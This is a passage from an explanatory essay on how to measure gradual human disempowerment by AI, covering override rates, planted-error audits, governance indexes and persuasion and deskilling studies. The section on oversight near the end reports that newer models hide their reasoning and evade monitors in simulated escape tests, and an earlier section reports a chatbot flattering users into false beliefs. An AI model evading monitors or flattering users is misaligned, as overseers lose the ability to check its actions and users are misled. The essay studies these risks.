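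Sahoo would also compare how long experts stay in agencies that prevent problems, such as flood forecasters, and in those that respond to them. Personnel departments already hold these records, which are hard to falsify. But the median length of service can mislead if an agency stops recruiting. Suppose ten forecasters have served 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 12, 15, 20 and 25 years, which gives a median of seven. If the three newest leave and nobody replaces them, the median rises to 12. AI that did the work of junior staff could have this effect, so the median needs to appear beside the number of recruits.

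Another indicator is whether institutions can coordinate with one another without AI. Nobody can observe this in normal operation, so emergency planners would have to test it with exercises. In 2016 Britain rehearsed its response to a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the organisers concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared. The government did not publish their report until October 2020, months into a real pandemic. Exercises can measure capacity directly, but they only help if the people who see the results act on them.

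Sahoo treats a falling rate of challenges to AI decisions as a sign that people have come to accept the AI's authority. Agencies could easily count appeals, but the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many decisions were wrong. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* cites figures from KFF, an American health policy organisation, on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans. Patients appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. Of every 1,000 refusals, patients overturned about 93 and left 885 unchallenged. Patients with strong cases are probably likelier to appeal, so a smaller share of the 885 may have been wrong, but the low appeal rate is not evidence that those refusals were right. AI could also raise the rate by making appeals easy to write, even as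 officials lost the ability to judge them.

The last sign is value drift, a shift in policy towards aims that no group of people has explicitly endorsed. Researchers could look for it by comparing budgets with election manifestos and opinion polls, but manifestos are vague and governments have always broken promises. If AI also influenced what voters wanted, policy and opinion would move together and the comparison would show no drift.

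The table gives a judgement of how the main proposals compare.

| Indicator | Moves before the loss? | Comparable over time? | Hard to game? | Tells help from displacement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of GDP | Partly | Only with a fixed way to value cheap AI work | Yes | No |
| AI share of corporate decisions | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI share of widely seen content | Yes | No, because detectors age | No | No |
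| Complexity of legislation | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Agency audits | Yes | If the tasks stay the same | Partly | Partly |
| People in decisive coalitions | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Decision-speed gap | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Expert tenure | Yes, if read with recruitment | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Coordination without AI | Yes | Partly | If nobody knows the date | Yes |
| Rate of challenge | Partly | Yes | No | No |
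| Value drift | No | No | Partly | No |

The indicators that are easy to collect measure ordinary work, where a capable official and one who has given up can look the same. Telling them apart requires an experiment or an exercise.

### Indexes of government that already exist

Using an existing index would take less work. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate more than 200 economies on six subjects. Government Effectiveness is the closest to institutional capacity and covers the quality of public services, the civil service and policymaking. The ratings combine 35 sources, including surveys of households and firms and assessments by experts (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*), and all of these sources record perceptions.

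The method treats each source as an imperfect signal of the quality of government. Sources with smaller errors count for more. If σ(k) is the typical error of source k, its weight is

w(k) = σ(k)⁻² / (1 + Σσ⁻²),

where the sum covers every source that rates the country. Suppose ten sources rate a country, each with an error of 0.7 on a scale where the standard deviation between countries is 1. Each source then has a weight of about 9.5%. If one of them noticed that the civil service had lost its expertise, and marked the country down by a full point, the country's score would fall by less than 0.1. The published margin of error would be about 0.35 either way. Averaging protects the index from one mistaken source, but it also hides one unusually observant source.

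The latest scores in the December 2025 edition are for 2024. On a scale from 0 to 100, the world average for Government Effectiveness was in the low to mid 50s. About 65% of economies scored higher than in 2004, and only about 0.5% had a statistically significant fall, compared with about 12% for Voice and Accountability, which covers elections, the media and oversight. The World Bank has since announced further governance data in *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026).

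These scores do little to reveal a hidden loss. Jiang and colleagues reuse a source's last rating until it publishes a new one, which can take several years, and they acknowledge that this can smooth out changes. In the same revision they dropped 27 political indicators, some because there was only weak evidence linking their subjects, such as the right to assemble peacefully, to economic outcomes. Dropping the indicators barely changed the scores, but a measure of public contestability should include the right to assemble. The World Bank warns that the scores are often too coarse to guide specific reforms.

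Jiang and colleagues argue that perceptions have the advantage of revealing the gap between what the law promises and what happens, for example when a country guarantees equal justice but its citizens report intimidation in court. That works because the citizens have noticed something wrong. Claimants at the benefits office, however, have noticed that they get their money in two days instead of 40, so they would rate the office higher.

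The other obvious candidate comes from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks several experts on each country to rate its politics, then uses a statistical model to adjust for strict and lenient raters. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, equality before the law, and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the government, among other things. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and found that the level of democracy for the average person was back at its 1978 level. The report estimates that 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, according to Democracy Without Borders.

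The index can change quickly. According to the V-Dem Institute, the US score fell by 24% within a year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179. The institute blames a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, including the politicisation of the civil service. The text of the US Constitution did not change in that time, so expert ratings can register a loss even when the most important formal rules stay the same. But the concentration of power caused public fights, which made it easy for the experts to see.

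A gradual handover to AI might not change a country's ratings in V-Dem, which surveys experts about how countries are governed. Suppose a parliament's staff write its bills and brief its committees today, and in ten years one AI system does both and also drafts the opposition's questions. Elections remain fair, ministers still answer to committees and judges still rule against the government. An expert asked whether the legislature questions the government in practice would correctly say yes. V-Dem could add a question about whether the parliament could write a budget without its AI supplier, but very few outsiders would know the answer. The raters might also come to rely on AI for their research. If most of them consulted the same system, their errors would no longer be independent, and combining many ratings would create false confidence.

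### When overrides fall from 8% to 1.2%

Of the trends Boudreaux suggested, the override rate is probably the easiest to collect and to misread. Suppose the software at a benefits office recommends decisions on 10,000 claims a month, and officials review every one. The software is wrong on 10% of claims, and the officials catch 80% of the errors without ever overriding a correct recommendation. They override 800 claims, or 8%, and miss 200 errors. Some years later, they override only 1.2%.

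The supplier might say its software has improved. If the software's error rate has fallen to 1.5%, it makes 150 errors, and the officials override 120 claims because they still catch 80% of the errors. The officials are as alert as before, and claimants are much better off because only 30 errors get through.

But the software might still be wrong on 10% of claims. If the officials have grown used to agreeing with it and catch only 12% of the 1,000 errors, that is also 120 overrides. The other 880 errors get through, more than four times as many as before.

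The office might also have started reviewing only a sample of claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes how AI could increase an insurer's output from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size, so reviewers check a smaller share. If the officials still catch 80% of the errors in the claims they review but review only 15% of claims, they again override 120 decisions and 880 errors get through.

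| | Software's error rate | Claims reviewed | Errors caught among those reviewed | Overrides per 10,000 claims | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 100% | 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Better software | 1.5% | 100% | 80% | 120 | 30 |
| Inattentive officials | 10% | 100% | 12% | 120 | 880 |
| Shrinking sample | 10% | 15% | 80% | 120 | 880 |

The office can plant errors to find out which of these has happened. An auditor inserts 200 wrong recommendations among the claims that officials review, tracks them, and cancels any that get through before they affect a real claimant. Alert officials catch about 160, and inattentive ones about 24. The auditor can then estimate the software's own error rate by dividing the override rate among reviewed claims by the share of planted errors caught. With alert officials who review everything, this gives 1.2% ÷ 80%, or 1.5%. With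 inattentive ones, it gives 1.2% ÷ 12%, or 10%. In the shrinking-sample case, officials review only 15% of claims, according to the office's records. They override 8% of the claims they review and catch 80% of the planted errors, which also gives 10%.

Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* recommends testing whether users can still detect a model's failures after repeated exposure to it. American airports have long tested luggage screeners in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried fake weapons and explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate that could not have been inferred from the length of the queues.

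Planted errors must resemble the software's real mistakes, which may be subtle, or officials will score too well. Planting errors can also make officials more alert. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. If the software makes 150 errors a month and the auditor plants 200 more, officials see errors more than twice as often as usual and may catch more of them. The experiment also casts doubt on the supplier's favorable explanation, because officials who rarely see an error will probably not keep catching 80% of them. Regularly planting errors might help keep them in practice.

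The method works only where an auditor can say what counts as a mistake, and there is no agreed error to plant in a decision about how much of a city's budget should go to housing. An auditor could still test for agenda control by removing a strong option from the software's shortlist, such as a clinic site beside the bus station. If the health board chooses among the three remaining sites and nobody asks about the missing one, the auditor has some evidence that the software is setting the board's agenda, which a list of board members would not show.

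## What has been measured so far

Few institutions test their officials by hiding options or planting errors, so research on human influence has mostly studied things that are easier to observe, such as chatbot conversations, medical examinations and opinion surveys.

### What people let a chatbot decide

*Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million conversations between the public and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic. AI models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect users' privacy. One model discarded conversations that were very unlikely to disempower anyone, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated three kinds of risk in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

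A conversation could distort a user's view of reality, for example if Claude agreed that the government was plotting against him. It could distort his value judgments if he let Claude decide what was right. Regularly asking whether he was a good person counted as a moderate case, and trusting only Claude's ethical guidance counted as a severe one. It could also distort his actions if he handed over decisions that depended on his values. Some users asked Claude to write entire romantic messages and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them, and apparently sent the messages word for word.

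Severe risks were rare. The most common of the three kinds, that Claude would severely distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in under 1% of those about software, the most common subject.

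These figures count conversations that could have misled someone. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude wrote and then regretting it. The researchers think the true figures are higher, because people who regret a decision may never go back and tell the chatbot. But the rating model also makes mistakes, which distort the results more when the cases being counted are rare. If it wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe".

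The researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret.

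This modestly supports the part of Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer flattering AI and companies sell less of the truthful kind. When Claude distorted reality, it was most often by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, and it rarely invented facts. Companies also use ratings to train their models, so the researchers tested a scoring model of the kind used in training, which favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. Letting the scoring model pick the best of up to 32 replies barely changed the share of chosen replies that were disempowering.

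Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, different kinds of people were leaving ratings, or people were confiding more freely in chatbots.

### Doctors with and without the software

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for lost skills because hospitals record how often doctors find something. A doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software but still did some examinations without it. The share of unaided examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 in the three months before the change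 to 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. It also gives reasons for caution about this one. The study did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, so the season or the mix of patients may have differed. For example, if doctors tended to use the software for patients who were likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the unaided examinations.

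Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After giving it up |
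|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed the same.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors worked unaided on some patients while still using the software on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never lost any skill. The software didn't help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it.

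AI might even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with the software did better in later colonoscopies, but the study followed only six doctors. None of these studies covers a job in which AI takes over the whole task, as it might in a tax office. If officials there could regain their skill within weeks, the office could safely delegate much more to AI.

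### Changing people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes. In an average setup, the AI moved them 9.4 points towards its side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive setup would move participants 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

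The models persuaded people mostly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point, but a model told to supply information was 27% more persuasive than one simply told to be persuasive. The most persuasive setups made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of about 6, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, because one model that Hackenburg and colleagues told to invent information became no more convincing. The researchers also trained a small, freely available model to choose its most persuasive replies, and it matched a much larger commercial one, so people who want this persuasive power may not need a leading AI company.

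*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans. The study compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. After eight hours of coaching with the same AI, the debaters still trailed it by about 4 points.

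AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters matched it. A human advocate might do as well as AI in a spoken debate, where neither can deliver 300 words in a second. In text, AI's advantage extended to behaviour, as it raised more than three times as much real money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

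In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had disagreed, but won signatures mainly among those who already sympathised. The participants were paid survey-takers, and signing a petition is a small commitment. Hackenburg and colleagues think it may be hard to get people to hold such conversations outside a paid survey.

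In all three studies, the researchers told the AI which side to argue. Whoever writes the instructions gains the influence, so the results bear more on power concentration than on people in general losing influence to AI. If two rival campaigns had equally good AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. An experiment in *Nature* comes closer to an effect that nobody chose. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. According to Nature Asia (2025), two commentators on the study pointed out that such models can spread inaccuracies unevenly between the two sides even when instructed to be truthful. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have put them on their guard.

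### What the US government has handed over

American agencies publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, and agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of these, including software that summarises clinical data.

The inventory is a poor measure of growth. Government Executive reports an increase of 105% over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, because the two figures start from different totals for 2024. NASA alone went from 18 listed uses to 425. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes a NASA spokeswoman who attributed the rise to changes in reporting, such as the inclusion of research projects,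 rather than any major change in actual use. Without NASA, Brookings' figure would be about 50%. The inventory also leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and nearly 60% of the uses whose status is known were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

The gaps in agencies' reporting on risk are more worrying. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring and appeals, for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. When an entry is missing, people outside the agency can't tell whether the safeguard exists. The FBI had not completed any of the risk requirements for the nine high-impact systems it listed as in operation in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau's chief AI officer later said it had approved 139 uses,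 compared with 50 in its published inventory.

Officials also decide whether an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision, and so whether the use counts as high-impact. Between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, agencies downgraded 32 uses that they had previously flagged, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Similarly, the government's personnel office has advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). An agency can therefore avoid the safeguards by having a person formally make the decision, no matter how closely that person follows the software.

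A human reviewer also needs time to think. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called human review "untenable" because the department had lost staff. One official's remark is weak evidence about the whole government, but it describes a decline in human review that an override rate can hide.

### Officials who overrule the software

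In field studies, how often officials depart from an algorithm's advice varies widely. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Clerks had little time and worried about having to justify a change to their supervisors. The government dropped the system in 2019.

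In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose whether a judge would see a program's recommendation on requiring cash bail in each of about 1,900 criminal cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 24% of the cases where the judge saw it and about 30% of the cases where the judge did not. The statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues concluded that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the program alone would generally have been worse. The experiment involved only one judge, so it is weak evidence of how judges in general behave.

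A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created conditions close to the planted-error test. The county's child welfare staff see a risk score when someone reports that a child may be in danger, and for a time the program displayed wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overruling the program sometimes required a supervisor's approval. The caller's account and the family's records also gave staff evidence that did not come from the program.

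These cases suggest that people can remain effective reviewers when they have their own information and a job that lets them disagree. But the programs gave only a score or a category. A modern AI system could also argue for each recommendation and answer an official's doubts immediately. Older evidence on overrides may overstate how often officials would override such systems, given how well they persuade members of the public.

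### Comments that nobody wrote

In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal government's public consultation. They made up more than half of the comments the consultation received. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

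A less benign case came in June 2025, when a southern California air quality board narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, a consultant had organised the emails through a company that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. The rules also had real opponents, including gas companies and worried homeowners, so it is unclear whether the emails changed the vote. Neither case shows the more serious failure that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe, in which an agency is so overwhelmed that it stops hearing genuine objections.

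### Oversight inside the AI companies

AI companies have the most advanced AI and the most experience of delegating to it. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. That figure doesn't measure how much the human did. Suppose an engineer handles 10 changes a day and spends 40 minutes on each. If AI lets her handle 40 a day, she has 10 minutes for each, and the company can still truthfully report that a human contributed to them all.

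Supervisors can also check an AI system by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this method is becoming less reliable. Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, newer models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

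The models did these things on instruction, so the tests show what they can do, not how often they would do it unprompted. Even so, the institute says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning. An official or a court trying to find out why a system refused someone's claim would face the same difficulty, usually with fewer experts and less access than the company that built the system.

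### Months and decades

The argument for gradual disempowerment concerns institutions over decades, but most of these studies followed individuals for minutes or months. Even the Norwegian trial, which was unusually long (November 2021 to June 2025), could not have detected a slow loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from an 18% fall in detection rate to an 8% rise. In Sahoo's slowest setting, an institution that delegates everything loses 5% of its capacity a year, which would leave it with half after about 14 years. A loss at that rate would probably not show up as a significant change in a trial like the Norwegian one.

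Influence on individuals changes a collective decision only if it pushes many of them the same way. *Who's in Charge?* measured how often conversations might mislead people, but not in which direction. None of these studies tested the premise the whole argument relies on, that governments and firms treat people worse once they need them less.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to simulate institutional failures before they happen. Simulations need few resources, but as with Sahoo's model, their results depend heavily on what the researchers assume. A government could learn more from its own introduction of AI. For example, a welfare ministry with 40 offices could give the software to 20 chosen at random, switch it off there for one week each year, and compare how well staff in all 40 handled claims without it. If using the software reduced an office's capacity to handle claims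 unaided by 5% a year, the first 20 offices would have about 77% of the others' capacity after five years, which is a large enough gap to notice. But the ministry would have to leave half of its claimants with the slower service for those five years, and by then the software on sale would be very different from the software it had tested.
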